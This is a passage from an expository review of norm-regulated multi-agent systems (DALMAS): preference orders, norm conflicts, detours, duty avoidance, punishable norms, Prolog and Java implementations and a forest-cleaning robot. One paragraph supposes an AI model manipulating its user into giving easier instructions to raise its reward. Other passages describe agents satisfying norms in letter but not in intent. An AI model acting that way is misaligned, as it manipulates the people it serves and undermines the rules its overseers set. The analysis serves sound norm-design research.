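The last three agents never entered a hazard zone in either condition. The norm reduced the deontic agent's rescues of its assigned victim by about 19 in every hundred compared with the amoral agent. When hazards took extra time, however, the deontic agent did better than the amoral one, with 81.3% against 72.6%, because going around them was often faster. In that condition, the agent's own task already gave it reason to do what the norm required.

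The utilitarian agent's penalty for exposure to hazards was small. Its utility function adds 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one on board, and subtracts 100 for each death, plus the time taken and the exposure to hazards. If each hazardous cell counts as one unit of exposure, five moves entirely through hazards lower the score by at most 35 points, 30 of them for time. Picking up a victim adds 50, so the detour still raises the score unless someone else dies in the meantime. A much larger penalty might have kept this agent out of the hazard zones too, but Muñoz-Avila and colleagues did not vary it.

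The deontic agent's norm is a preference relation over states. Before each move, the agent checks whether another move would lead to a normatively better state and, if so, makes that move instead. If every possible move led into a hazard, it would still move, whereas a strict filter would stop it. Because the agent never entered a hazard, the experiment cannot show how much this difference matters.

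The dutiful agent saved more people on average than the utilitarian-deontic agent, 1.54 against 1.36, even though it turned down detours that would have cost the assigned victim's life and made at most one extra rescue per mission. The utilitarian-deontic agent accepted permitted detours that immediately raised its utility, and this short-sighted rule led to fewer rescues overall. Adding a constraint can therefore improve results even by the measure the utility function was meant to serve.

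### Whether norms reduce to preferences

If a priority ranking can reproduce what a filter does, perhaps norms are only preferences of a special kind, since the two can produce the same behaviour. In any situation with at least one permissible act, we can move all the permissible acts above the prohibited ones and otherwise leave the order unchanged. An agent with this new ranking and no norms makes the same choices as the original. A DALMAS lets the ranking vary with the situation, so a designer could do this in every such situation, and an observer would see no difference.

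The two designs differ when someone changes the norms. The combined ranking puts the act worth 4 above the act worth 9 without recording that the agent prefers the second. If the owner repeals the norm, only the filter design determines what the agent will do next. If twenty robots with different desires share a norm, changing it means rewriting one norm in the filter design but twenty rankings in the combined design.

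Economists have had a similar debate about people. In *Norm-Constrained Choices*, Xu (2007) discusses Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who never takes the last apple from the bowl. The guest prefers taking an apple to taking nothing when two are left, but prefers taking nothing when only one is left. No single ranking of "take an apple" and "take nothing" explains both choices.

A defender of preferences can reply that taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and has its own place in the ranking. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, likewise allows preferences to depend on how a choice comes about and who makes it. For example, a guest might happily eat the last apple if the host handed it over. But if the options can be redescribed freely enough, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Xu instead treats the norm as a constraint on choice,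 and adapts the economists' test of whether a ranking explains someone's choices to account for that constraint. This resembles the division between norms and desires in a DALMAS.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences derive from values, norms and reasons, rather than the other way round. They criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach to AI, which treats people's preferences as the basic standard for a system's behaviour. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's comparisons of its answers. These people usually judge how well each answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, so their "preferences" are evidence about the norm that the training is really meant to target.

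They also argue that expected utility theory specifies how an agent should act on its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that a bare ordering of A over B over C contains no reasons, so an agent can't use it to reason about norms.

Defenders of preferences can reply that preferences should first be corrected, by removing the effects of bias or addiction, or by asking what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this when people are still learning what they want. They doubt that it helps when someone's values themselves change, because neither the old nor the new preferences need be better informed. Defenders can also let utility depend on social norms and on what other people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a function represents the influence of a norm without indicating whether that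 influence is appropriate, which matters since some norms are oppressive.

Another objection is that people also disagree about norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on one ranking of all outcomes, which is plausible for rules such as traffic law but less so for contested moral questions. They present their work as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument.

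The behavioural argument shows that a ranking can reproduce the choices of a norm-regulated agent. It does not show that the norm came from anyone's preferences, or that the norm is better stored in the ranking. The criticism of preferentism supports keeping norms separate from preferences, but it also applies to the preference half of a DALMAS, which takes the agent's ranking as given and contains no reasons for it.

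### Complete and transitive preferences

A weak order requires that the agent can compare any two acts. This is reasonable for a robot that only collects waste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept complete rankings for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily weigh quality against cost. The requirement is less reasonable for hard choices, such as their example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

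That person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. We can test this by adding $100 to one of them. If the two were equally good, the person would now prefer the one with the extra money, but they probably still prefer neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences.

The main argument against such gaps is that others could exploit them. Suppose the person can stay and receive $100. They swap this for moving, which they cannot compare with it, and then swap moving for staying without the money. Neither swap goes against their preferences, yet they have lost $100. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. A DALMAS agent could follow this rule only if the designer recorded its rejected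 options in the state.

Gaps in an agent's preference order can even be useful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that earns a reward for carrying out whatever instruction it has. If it adds up rewards across instructions, it has an incentive to talk its user into giving easier ones. They suggest that the assistant have complete preferences over outcomes under any fixed sequence of instructions, but no preferences between outcomes under different sequences. They say it is unclear how to build this at scale. A DALMAS agent ranks only the acts available now, so it has no incentive to influence later instructions unless the designer includes the value of later situations in its utility function.

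Transitivity is easier to defend. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. According to *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an AI system that copied such a cycle from a person would imitate an oversight instead of serving that person's interests. The paper therefore recommends ruling out cycles when asking people for their preferences. A utility function rules them out automatically.

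A group's preferences are harder to represent than one person's. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a circle even though each person's ranking is transitive. The same paper suggests keeping only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. The result is transitive but far from complete, since in this example no comparisons remain.

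The general version of a DALMAS also allows rankings that leave some options uncompared. But a robot may have to act before anyone has settled how its options compare, a problem that Sen calls "decisional inescapability". The rule for choosing an act would then have to accept an act that no other act ranks above, instead of requiring one that ranks at least as high as all the rest.

### Whose preferences the order expresses

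An artificial agent's "desires" come from people, and different people may want different things from it. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*. An agent may act on behalf of its user, or on behalf of a designer, distributor or regulator responsible for many such agents. Thoma argues that the choice between them affects how the agent should treat risk.

The collector's choice between four certain kilos and an even chance of ten shows why. The owner of one collector may reasonably prefer the four kilos to a gamble with a 50% chance of nothing. A manufacturer with a thousand collectors facing the same choice, each with an independent chance, can expect about 5,000 kilos if they all go east and exactly 4,000 if they all go north. The total from going east is almost certain to be between 4,500 and 5,500 kilos, so the manufacturer has good reason to ignore the risk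 to any single collector.

An agent could serve everyone by combining their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone's preferences and the agent's own satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the agent prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem also assumes that people share the same beliefs, and it doesn't specify the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's utilities may not be comparable, and that no developer has an incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially. They propose that an assistant promote its user's interests within norms that protect other people. In a DALMAS, the user's wishes would then determine the ranking, and other people's claims would determine the norms.

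*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods fix people's preferences when the data is collected, while the people and their circumstances keep changing. Updating the ranking from the user's latest wishes brings a different risk. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that changes what they want. A designer who updates the ranking this way therefore also needs norms about how the agent may influence the user's wishes.

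In the rescue simulation, the user wanted a particular victim saved, but the utility function gave all victims equal weight. The utilitarian-deontic agent followed this function and rescued the assigned victim in about half of its missions. The dutiful agent used the same function but treated the user's assignment as a constraint, and it rescued the assigned victim in about four missions out of five.

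## Choosing the best permissible act, and what to do when there is none

In a deterministic DALMAS, the agent to move finds its best permissible acts, $\Gamma(\omega, s)$, lets the tie-breaker $\gamma$ pick one of them, performs it and passes the turn to the next agent, $\tau(\omega)$. Odelstad and Boman write these steps as one function from situations to situations:

$$f(\omega, s) = \langle \tau(\omega),\ [\gamma(\Gamma(\omega, s))](\omega, s) \rangle.$$

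The first part of the result is the next agent, and the second is the new state. Applying $f$ to the starting situation $k$ times gives the *k-event run*:

$$\langle \omega_0, s_0 \rangle,\ f(\omega_0, s_0),\ f^2(\omega_0, s_0),\ \dots,\ f^k(\omega_0, s_0).$$

Since $f$ is deterministic, a run that returns to an earlier situation repeats everything that followed that situation. A system with finitely many situations must therefore end up in a cycle, as Colour and Form did.

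The tie-breaker $\gamma$ depends only on which acts tie, not on the agent or the state, which can produce silly behaviour. Suppose a lone collector wants only to increase the number of kilos it has gathered, and there is no waste on or next to its path, so all its moves tie. If $\gamma$ selects the first available move in the order north, east, south, west, the collector goes north to the edge of the grid and then east to the corner. There it can go only south or west, so it goes south, and then north back to the corner. It repeats these two moves forever, even if there is waste elsewhere on the grid.

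A weak order guarantees a best act if the permissible set is finite and not empty. An infinite set may have none. If a robot must drive slower than five kilometres an hour and prefers to go faster, every permissible speed is worse than some other permissible speed. Changing the limit to "at most five" makes five the best permissible speed.

### When every act is prohibited

An empty permissible set is a more serious problem. Suppose it is Robot 1's turn among the waste collectors, with Robot 2 directly east of it and Robot 3 directly north. It shares six squares with each of them, and its only acts are the four moves:

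| Robot 1 goes | Then shares with Robot 2 | Then shares with Robot 3 | Prohibited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 4 | 9 | n7 |
| east | 9 | 4 | n7 |
| south | 4 | 3 | n6 |
| west | 3 | 4 | n6 |

North and east are occupied, so those moves are not feasible under Odelstad and Boman's definition of a state. Moving either south or west would reduce one overlap from six squares to three, but n6 requires at least four, so Robot 1 has no permissible act.

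The collectors can get into this position without breaking any rule. Robot 3 could have arrived from the square to its west, which would have raised its overlap with Robot 1 from four to six and with Robot 2 from two to four. The rules permit both changes. Robot 1 is stuck if it has the next turn, but if Robot 2 has the next turn, it can go north or south, and Robot 1 will then be able to move.

When the agent has no permissible act to choose from, $f$ still formally yields an act, because Odelstad and Boman define $\gamma$ for every set of acts, including the empty set. But the agent would be not allowed or not able to perform that act, so their definitions do not settle what it should do.

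Adding a "stay put" act solves Robot 1's problem, because both overlaps then remain at six. All eight rules allow the overlap to stay the same, so none prohibits staying put. As long as the program reads the rules as a written list, the permissible set is never empty with this act available.

It does not ensure that the collectors get anywhere. Four collectors that start in a two-by-two square each have neighbours on two sides, as Robot 1 does, so each can only stay put. None of them ever makes room for the others. (They cannot form this square by permitted moves, because the last to join would have to go from sharing three squares with a neighbour to sharing six, which n4 prohibits.)

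An extra act also helps only if the norms permit it. In the example of the holiday cottage with a dog and no warning sign, the owner could already pass, but passing broke both rules.

### Four remedies

If no act satisfies all the norms, the designer must decide what the agent does instead. It can help to compare Robot 1, before it has the extra act, with the robot in the timber yard. Suppose the saw is running, a child is in the yard and the conveyor is jammed. One norm requires the saw to be off and another requires it to be on.

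| Remedy | Robot 1 | Timber-yard robot |
|---|---|---|
| stop the run | the simulation ends | the simulation ends |
| always allow inaction | stays put | leaves the saw running |
| rank the norms (n7 above n6, child above conveyor) | goes south or west | turns the saw off |
| choose the least serious violation (weights in the same order) | goes south or west | turns the saw off |

Hjelmblom and Odelstad's program stops the run when an agent has no permissible act. This is useful in a simulation because it shows the designer exactly where the norms fail. But it also stops agents that could still have moved, and outside a simulation, events continue after the program stops.

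They also consider letting the agent be "confused" and do nothing, but object that inaction would then always be permissible, even when the norms prohibit it. A designer can reduce this problem by allowing inaction only when the norms prohibit everything else, so that a duty still applies whenever there is a permissible way to fulfil it. Inaction can still be dangerous, as it is for the child in the timber yard.

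Developers of language models face the same choice. In the April version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to "default to inaction" when two of the spec's highest-level principles conflict. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude is not to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because failing to help also has downsides.

The designer can rank norms by importance. The program then goes down the list and removes the acts each norm prohibits, skipping any norm that would leave no acts. The Model Spec ranks instructions in a similar way because instructions from the company, developers and users can conflict, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains. A ranking cannot settle conflicts between norms of equal rank, which is why the Model Spec needs its default.

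It also cannot settle a conflict between two applications of one norm. Going west breaks n6 with regard to Robot 2, and going south breaks it with regard to Robot 3. The program can only skip n6 altogether and choose according to Robot 1's preferences.

To choose the least serious violation, an agent needs a measure of seriousness, and counting violations is a poor one. Each of Robot 1's four moves breaks one rule once, so by that count driving into another robot is no worse than backing away from it. The count also changes if someone splits a norm into two that together have the same effect. Weights can correct both faults, but unlike a ranking, they allow many minor violations to outweigh a major one, so the agent may commit the major one to avoid them.

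For Robot 1, a simpler solution than any of these would be to rewrite rule n6, which is odd anyway, so that collectors may back away from each other.

### Detours

The norms of a DALMAS regulate one step at a time, so an agent may be able to reach a result in several steps that it may not reach in one. Suppose Robot 2 is two columns east of Robot 1 in the same row, with seven kilos of waste on the square between them. They share three squares. If Robot 1 went east, they would share six, which n4 prohibits. But if Robot 2 stays where it is, Robot 1 can go round:

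| Move | Squares shared before | Squares shared after | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | 3 | 2 | yes |
| east | 2 | 4 | yes |
| south | 4 | 6 | yes |

Robot 1 ends up on the square that it was not permitted to enter directly.

An agent that looks only one step ahead may never find this route. Suppose Robot 1 is allowed to stay put, and its utility is the kilos it has gathered minus its distance from the nearest waste. Robot 1 starts one square from the waste, and every permitted move would leave it two squares away, so it never moves.

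An agent that plans ahead compares whole sequences of acts, each permissible in the state where the agent would perform it. If each move reduces a plan's value by one kilo, the detour is worth $7 - 3 = 4$, while the direct move would have been worth $7 - 1 = 6$. For this agent, n4 lowers the best achievable value by two kilos. The designer can build the planning into the ranking, without changing the choice rule, by setting each state's value to the best total the agent can still reach from it through permissible acts. The agent must then also predict what Robot 2 will do in the meantime.

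The detour defeats the purpose of n4 if the norm is meant to keep collectors from standing side by side. But if n4 is meant to make them approach each other corner first, Robot 1 has complied with it fully, like a driver who goes round the block because of a "no left turn" sign.

In that case, the designer could prohibit the end state itself by attaching T7 for "the blocks share six squares" to a ground that always holds. This blocks every route to that state and also prevents the position in which Robot 1 was stuck. But a collector with one neighbour diagonally to the north-east and another diagonally to the south-west would share six squares with one of them whichever way it moved. Without a "stay put" act, it would again have no permissible act.

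The designer could instead write a norm about the route. If the state includes the system's history, the ground can be "the blocks shared three squares in any of the last three states", counting the present one, and the consequence can be a ban on sharing six. This rules out the detour in the table, but Robot 1 can avoid the new norm by staying put once before its final move. A norm that covers the entire history would prevent this, but it would also keep two collectors from ever standing side by side once they had shared three squares, however long ago.

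A history of states may also lack the information needed to apply a norm. For example, a white building stays white whether an agent paints it white or does nothing. Odelstad and Boman therefore distinguish dependence on earlier states from dependence on earlier acts. In a deterministic system, the starting situation and the acts since then determine all the states in between, but different acts can produce the same states.

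### Avoiding a duty

A planning agent can also avoid a duty by keeping its ground false. Under one of Odelstad's norms, if a patch of forest has only one undamaged tree of a desirable diameter, the robot shall save that tree. Suppose a patch has two such trees, and the robot would rather clear it completely. If it fells one, it must save the other. But if it has a tool that can fell both at once, it can clear the patch without ever leaving just one such tree, so the norm never applies.

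The timber yard norm has a similar gap. It forbids the robot from starting the saw while a person is in the yard, but not from keeping it running. A robot that expects a visitor therefore has a reason to start the saw just before the visitor arrives.

Rewriting the norms can close both gaps. The forest norm should apply to any patch with at least one desirable tree, and require at least one to remain in the next state. The saw norm should have T7 as its consequence, so that the robot must have the saw off whenever a person is there.

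It is sometimes acceptable for an agent to keep a norm's ground false. A robot that locks the yard's gate before it starts work also avoids the duty to keep the saw off, and the owner may be glad of it. Similarly, a person can avoid the duty to keep promises by making none. For each norm, the designer has to decide whether it matters how the agent becomes free of the duty. If it does, the designer has to broaden the norm's ground or add a second norm to regulate the acts that make the ground false.

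### Why choices under norms can look inconsistent

An agent that follows norms can seem not to know what it wants. Sen's dinner guest would like an apple but never takes the last one. Let $x$ be taking nothing, $y$ taking one apple and $z$ taking another, and let $C(S)$ be what the guest chooses from the menu $S$:

$$C(\{x, y\}) = \{x\}, \qquad C(\{x, y, z\}) = \{y\}.$$

These choices violate a standard test of consistency, which requires that someone who picks an option from a large menu also picks it from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest picks $y$ from three options but not from two. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

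A DALMAS agent with a fixed ranking can behave just like the guest. Suppose it always prefers taking an apple to taking nothing, and is subject to the norm that if there is an apple in the bowl, the bowl must not be empty in the next state. The agent may take an apple if the bowl holds two, but must take nothing if it holds only one. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but the set of permissible acts is different.

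In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) turn this idea into a general theory. They represent a norm as a set of pairs $(S, w)$, each meaning that one may not choose $w$ from the menu $S$. The guest's norm consists of the single pair $(\{x, y\}, y)$. A person's choices are rational under a norm if there is a ranking by which the person always chooses the best option the norm permits. The choice rule of a DALMAS has the same form. Sen's 1997 article describes a similar procedure, in which a person first restricts the menu to permissible options and then looks for one that none of the others outranks.

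Economists traditionally infer that someone who chose $x$ when $y$ was available likes $x$ at least as much as $y$. Bossert and Suzumura allow this inference only if the norm permitted $y$. We therefore learn nothing about whether the guest likes apples when they leave the last one. If they take one of two, we learn that they like having an apple at least as much as having nothing, and this no longer conflicts with their leaving the last one.

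Bossert and Suzumura also prove which choices are rational under a given norm. If a person's choices, taken together, show that they rank a permitted option at least as high as every other permitted option on the menu, they must choose it, possibly along with others that are equally good. The test for a transitive ranking also counts comparisons implied by a chain, such as $x$ over $z$ when the choices rank $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$. Without a norm, the test reduces to the traditional one.

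Bossert and Suzumura assume that a norm leaves at least one permitted option on every menu. In an example from Sen's 1997 article, a government bans every newspaper except its own. A reader who might have chosen the government's paper from among several now refuses to buy it in protest. If the menu contains only that paper, the reader chooses nothing, which their theory excludes. Adding "buy no newspaper" to the menu solves the problem, as "stay put" did for Robot 1.

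### Inferring preferences and norms from behaviour

Someone who watches an agent without knowing its norms can easily misread its preferences. For example, an observer who saw Chroma change form at every turn would conclude that changing form was its first choice.

Inferring the norms is just as difficult, because different combinations of norms and preferences can produce the same behaviour. Here are three explanations of the guest's choices:

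| What the guest prefers | Norm | Last apple | Two apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| an apple to nothing | do not take the last apple | leaves it because of the norm | takes one by preference |
| nothing to an apple | accept an apple if there are plenty | leaves it by preference | takes one because of the norm |
| neither | do only what the guest in fact does | leaves it because of the norm | takes one because of the norm |

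Explanations of the third kind can account for any behaviour. If a norm prohibits everything a person does not choose, and the person is indifferent between all options, their choices are rational under that norm. Bossert and Suzumura place no limits on where norms come from or what they prohibit, so their theory can rule out behaviour only if we have independent evidence of the norm.

Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, studies how to infer norms from choices, and characterises the choices that would be rational under only one norm. A norm that prohibits everything unchosen always makes the choices rational, so in these cases it must be the only norm that does. Preference then cannot explain any of the person's rejections. Most people reject many things because they like something else better, so their behaviour is compatible with more than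 one norm.

The menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This is inconsistent in the same way as the guest's behaviour, but explaining it does not require a norm. The offer of cocaine changes what the person believes about the acquaintance, and so about what having tea there would be like.

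Hjelmblom and Odelstad suggest an experiment in which people watch a DALMAS and try to work out its norms. Observers could expect little success with the waste collectors, because five of the eight rules never rule out a move and so would not affect the team's behaviour. They could at best reconstruct the table of permitted moves, and only the parts that the collectors' preferences lead them to test. They would learn more by changing the circumstances. For example, someone who wants to know whether the dinner guest likes apples could leave the guest alone with one, where dinner-table norms do not apply.

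### Norms that an agent can break

Agents in a DALMAS cannot break its norms, so a law they can break has to be written as a right to punish whoever breaks it. Odelstad and Boman say normative positions can easily express such a right, with or without a duty to use it, but they do not write out the norms.

A right to punish is not enough by itself. In a DALMAS, every act is permissible unless a norm prohibits it, so without further norms any agent may punish any other. The designer has to prohibit punishing the innocent. Suppose a collector may enter another's protected block but can be fined five kilos for it, and the state records who has done so without paying. When it is Robot 2's turn, two norms apply:

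| Ground | Robot 2's position for "Robot 1 has just paid a fine" |
|---|---|
| Robot 1 has an unpunished violation | T1: free in every respect |
| Robot 1 has no unpunished violation | T4: may not see to it |

To make punishment a duty, the designer replaces T1 with T5.

Whether the fine deters the agents depends on how far ahead they look. Suppose Robot 1 can gather seven kilos by breaking the rule or three by obeying it. If it ranks only the next state, it breaks the rule, because the fine comes later, on Robot 2's turn. If it accounts for the fine and expects it with probability $p$, breaking the rule yields $7 - 5p$ kilos on average, which is more than three when $p$ is below 0.8.

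That probability depends on what Robot 2 wants. If imposing a fine uses up its turn and brings it nothing, Robot 2 will prefer to gather waste whenever there is some nearby. It may punish more often if it can keep the five kilos. If it has an unbreakable duty to punish, the fine is certain, and obeying becomes the better choice for Robot 1, yielding three kilos instead of two. The designer could make the duty to punish breakable too, with a fine for neglecting it, but then some agent has to impose that fine. In a DALMAS, such a chain can end with a norm that no agent can break.

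#### Agents that weigh compliance

Many researchers prefer agents that decide for themselves whether to comply with norms. Riveret (2008), in *Interactions between Normative Systems and Software Cognitive Agents*, argues that software needs autonomy to adapt to changes its designers did not foresee, but that people still want some control over it. On this view, norms guide an autonomous agent from outside and make the agent more likely to comply, and so easier to trust, but it can still violate them in some circumstances.

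Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, add that breaking a norm may be the only way to achieve some goals. They build on the belief-desire-intention model, a common design in which an agent chooses among plans in the light of its beliefs and goals. Their agent scores each plan as follows:

$$\text{utility} = \text{base utility} + f \cdot w_f - v \cdot w_v,$$

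where $f$ is the number of norms the plan fulfils, $v$ is the number it violates, and $w_f$ and $w_v$ are weights. The designer can also set a limit on the number of violations and discard any plan that exceeds it.

Their example is an emergency team in a flood. The team must isolate area 1, evacuate its residents to another area and send in emergency services from a third. One norm prohibits evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the services to come from nearby, which here means from area 2, 3 or 4. With a base utility of zero and both weights set to one, the six possible plans score as follows:

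| Evacuate to | Services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to use nearby services | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| area 2 | area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| area 3 | area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| area 3 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| area 4 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent simulates each plan from beginning to end because the plan itself changes which norms apply. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which triggers the ban on evacuating people there. An agent that checked only each plan's first act would find nothing wrong with any of the plans.

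The scoring also has some weaknesses. Sending people to an unsafe area with help from nearby scores the same as sending them to a safe area with help from further away, because in each case one fulfilment cancels one violation. A designer who cares more about the first norm has to give each norm its own weight. Rewarding fulfilment can also create the opposite problem to duty avoidance, since an agent can raise its score by creating duties that are easy to fulfil. Setting $w_f$ to zero removes this incentive, but the agent still has a reason to avoid duties it would otherwise violate.

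An agent that can decide to break a norm may decide wrongly, or someone may talk it into breaking one. Anthropic gives this as a reason for a short list of "hard constraints" on Claude, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should weigh most considerations against each other, but the hard constraints filter the acts it may consider, and a persuasive argument for crossing one should make it more suspicious. Anthropic accepts that this will occasionally lead to the wrong choice because it considers reliability more important.

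A DALMAS can combine the two approaches in the same way, by making a few prohibitions unbreakable and treating compliance with the other norms as a factor in the ranking. If the unbreakable norms prohibit only things the agent would actively do, as Anthropic's list does, and the agent can always decline to act, these norms can never leave the permissible set empty.

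## Building such agents and testing them

The DALMAS began as a set of mathematical definitions. Hjelmblom implemented them as a program, dnrDALMAS, and described it in a 2008 technical report. The program is a module written in Prolog. Prolog programs consist of facts and if-then rules, and the computer answers questions by searching for what follows from them. The code is available under an open licence on the project's public SourceForge page, *dnrDALMAS* (2006).

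The modeller defines the parts that differ from one system to another: the agents, the acts and their results, the utility function, the turn order, and a test for every condition that appears in a norm. The module handles everything else. Its central rule, "prohibited", checks an act against the norms. The only early evidence about speed is Odelstad's informal report that the program runs without noticeable delays.

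jDALMAS, the Java library of 2009, adds a graphical front end. The Prolog program becomes a "logic server", which answers questions about the system much as a database server answers questions about stored data. The modeller has to write two more pieces of code, one to translate between the Java and Prolog programs and one to draw the state on the screen. After that, a user can add agents, acts and norms through a control panel and ask for the next situation.

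Hjelmblom and Odelstad used the library to build Colour and Form and a version of the waste collectors. Their collectors can pass as well as move, and they pick up the waste on the square they are leaving. Each collector rates a move by the waste on the squares around its destination, so it can detect waste two squares away. The programs showed that the design runs and that a user can watch it. Hjelmblom and Odelstad don't report how much waste the collectors picked up, with or without the norm.

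The transition-system framework of 2013 and 2014 handles one step at a time. The modeller supplies a state, the agent to move, its acts and a set of norms, and the program returns the permissible acts. Other software can therefore query it. Hjelmblom suggests that an agent could consult it about the laws of its society, or about a private set of norms that serves as its ethics. The norms are not part of the state, so no act can alter them and they can change only from outside.

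### Rooms

Hjelmblom demonstrated the framework with Rooms, a program adapted from an example by Craven and Sergot. Male and female agents move between three rooms in a row, one at a time. Each can stay, or go left or right if there is a doorway. Female agents prefer going left to staying, and staying to going right. Male agents have the opposite preferences.

There is one norm. Its ground is that two agents are of opposite sex, and its consequence is that T7 applies to their being alone in the same room. The norm covers every such pair, so an agent may neither join a lone agent of the opposite sex nor leave two others of opposite sex alone together.

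A female agent, f1, acts first. She wants to go left, but the norm prohibits this because a male agent, m2, is alone in the next room. There is no doorway to her right, so her only permissible act is to stay.

Hjelmblom reports no measurements for Rooms, but a small case is easy to work by hand. Suppose there are only three agents, with m1 in the left room, m2 in the middle and f1 on the right:

| Turn | Agent | First choice | Act | Left / middle / right afterwards |
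|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f1 | left: alone with m2, prohibited | stay | m1 / m2 / f1 |
| 2 | m1 | right: permissible | right | empty / m1, m2 / f1 |
| 3 | m2 | right: alone with f1, prohibited | stay | empty / m1, m2 / f1 |
| 4 | f1 | left: permissible | left | empty / f1, m1, m2 / empty |
| 5 | m1 | right: leaves f1 and m2 alone, prohibited | stay | empty / f1, m1, m2 / empty |
| 6 | m2 | right: leaves f1 and m1 alone, prohibited | stay | empty / f1, m1, m2 / empty |
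| 7 | f1 | left: permissible | left | f1 / m1, m2 / empty |
| 8 | m1 | right: permissible | right | f1 / m2 / m1 |
| 9 | m2 | right: permissible | right | f1 / empty / m1, m2 |

Every agent gets where it wanted to be after nine turns, compared with five without the norm. If m1 is removed, the other two can never pass each other, because they would have to share a room on the way. Both always have a permissible act, but neither reaches the far end.

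This version is also small enough to check completely. Three agents in three rooms make 27 states, and with three possible movers there are 81 situations. In eight of them the agent to move has no permissible act. For example, if f1 and m1 are alone on the left and m2 is on the right, m2 cannot separate them or join them in one move, so T7 prohibits all of m2's acts.

All eight situations start with a pair already alone together. If a run starts without such a pair, the norm prevents one from forming, and staying put is always permissible. A modeller who wants to allow other starting positions could use T4, which prohibits only creating such a pair. The drawback is that a pair already alone could then stay alone together.

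### What it costs to check a norm

To apply a norm, the program tries every assignment of agents to the norm's variables. Hjelmblom estimates that the worst-case time for each norm is roughly proportional to $n^\nu$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $\nu$ is the number of places in the norm's ground or consequence, whichever has more.

| Places | Checks with 10 agents | Checks with 100 agents |
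|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures are for one norm and one turn. If 100 agents each take a turn, a single three-place norm needs 100 million checks.

Hjelmblom expects scale to remain a problem even after optimisation, and suggests storing only the minimal norms. That would leave fewer norms to check, but the computation needed to check each one would still grow at the same rate.

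Knowledge of the particular system can reduce the number of checks further. If a norm always concerns the agent about to move, the program can fill that place first, so a three-place norm with 100 agents needs 10,000 checks instead of a million. For the waste collectors, the program can also skip distant agents, because a collector's move can change its overlap only with collectors at most three rows and three columns away. With one collector to a square, there are at most 48 of those, however large the team.

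### The forest cleaner

Forest cleaning means thinning a young stand of trees before any are worth selling. A human cleaner decides tree by tree what to remove, and a robot would need rules to do the same. In 2007, Odelstad described a norm-regulated cleaner as work in progress, and Hjelmblom later listed a forest cleaner among the systems implemented with the Prolog and Java software.

The modeller divides the stand into numbered areas. A state records the trees, which areas the robot has cleaned and which area comes next. The modeller must also supply the norms, a utility function and a forest. Because field trials are slow and expensive, Odelstad's colleagues built a simulator. It uses field data about a type of forest, such as the diameter, species and damage of its trees, to generate new stands of the same type.

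Two of Odelstad's sample norms are sensible but have no effect. The first permits the robot to remove a damaged tree that is too thin if the area has at least one undamaged tree of a desirable diameter. A DALMAS already permits everything that no norm prohibits, so this permission changes nothing.

The second norm forbids saving a damaged tree if it stands within half a metre of a good tree and further than half a metre from other undamaged trees. If the norm is read simply as "may not see to it that the tree is standing", it prohibits only acts that change the tree from not standing to standing. But the tree is already standing, and saving it means leaving it there, so the robot could save every such tree without breaking the norm. The modeller needs T7, which requires that the tree is no longer standing after the robot acts.

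Odelstad also considers how to score the results. One procedure may do better than another on one stand and worse on the next, so a score for a single stand does not show which procedure is better in general. Even a single stand has several properties to measure, such as the number of trees per unit area and the average distance between them. Odelstad proposes scoring each property separately and then combining the scores, for instance by adding or multiplying them. If people cannot agree on how to combine them, the separate scores still allow a partial comparison.

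Odelstad's paper reports no scores for the norm-regulated cleaner. The simulations it cites used a different set of rules, based on a Swedish group's work that drew partly on interviews with professional cleaners. In *A Decision Support System for Selective Cleaning*, that group (Vestlund, Nordfjell and colleagues, 2006) used data from 17 young forest stands to develop a system that selects trees by features such as species and position, and tested it in simulation. A norm-regulated cleaner could be compared with this system.

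### Searching for better norms

The effect of a set of norms on a group of agents is hard to predict, so Odelstad proposes trying every possible set of minimal norms and keeping the one that scores best. The idea goes back to Odelstad and Boman.

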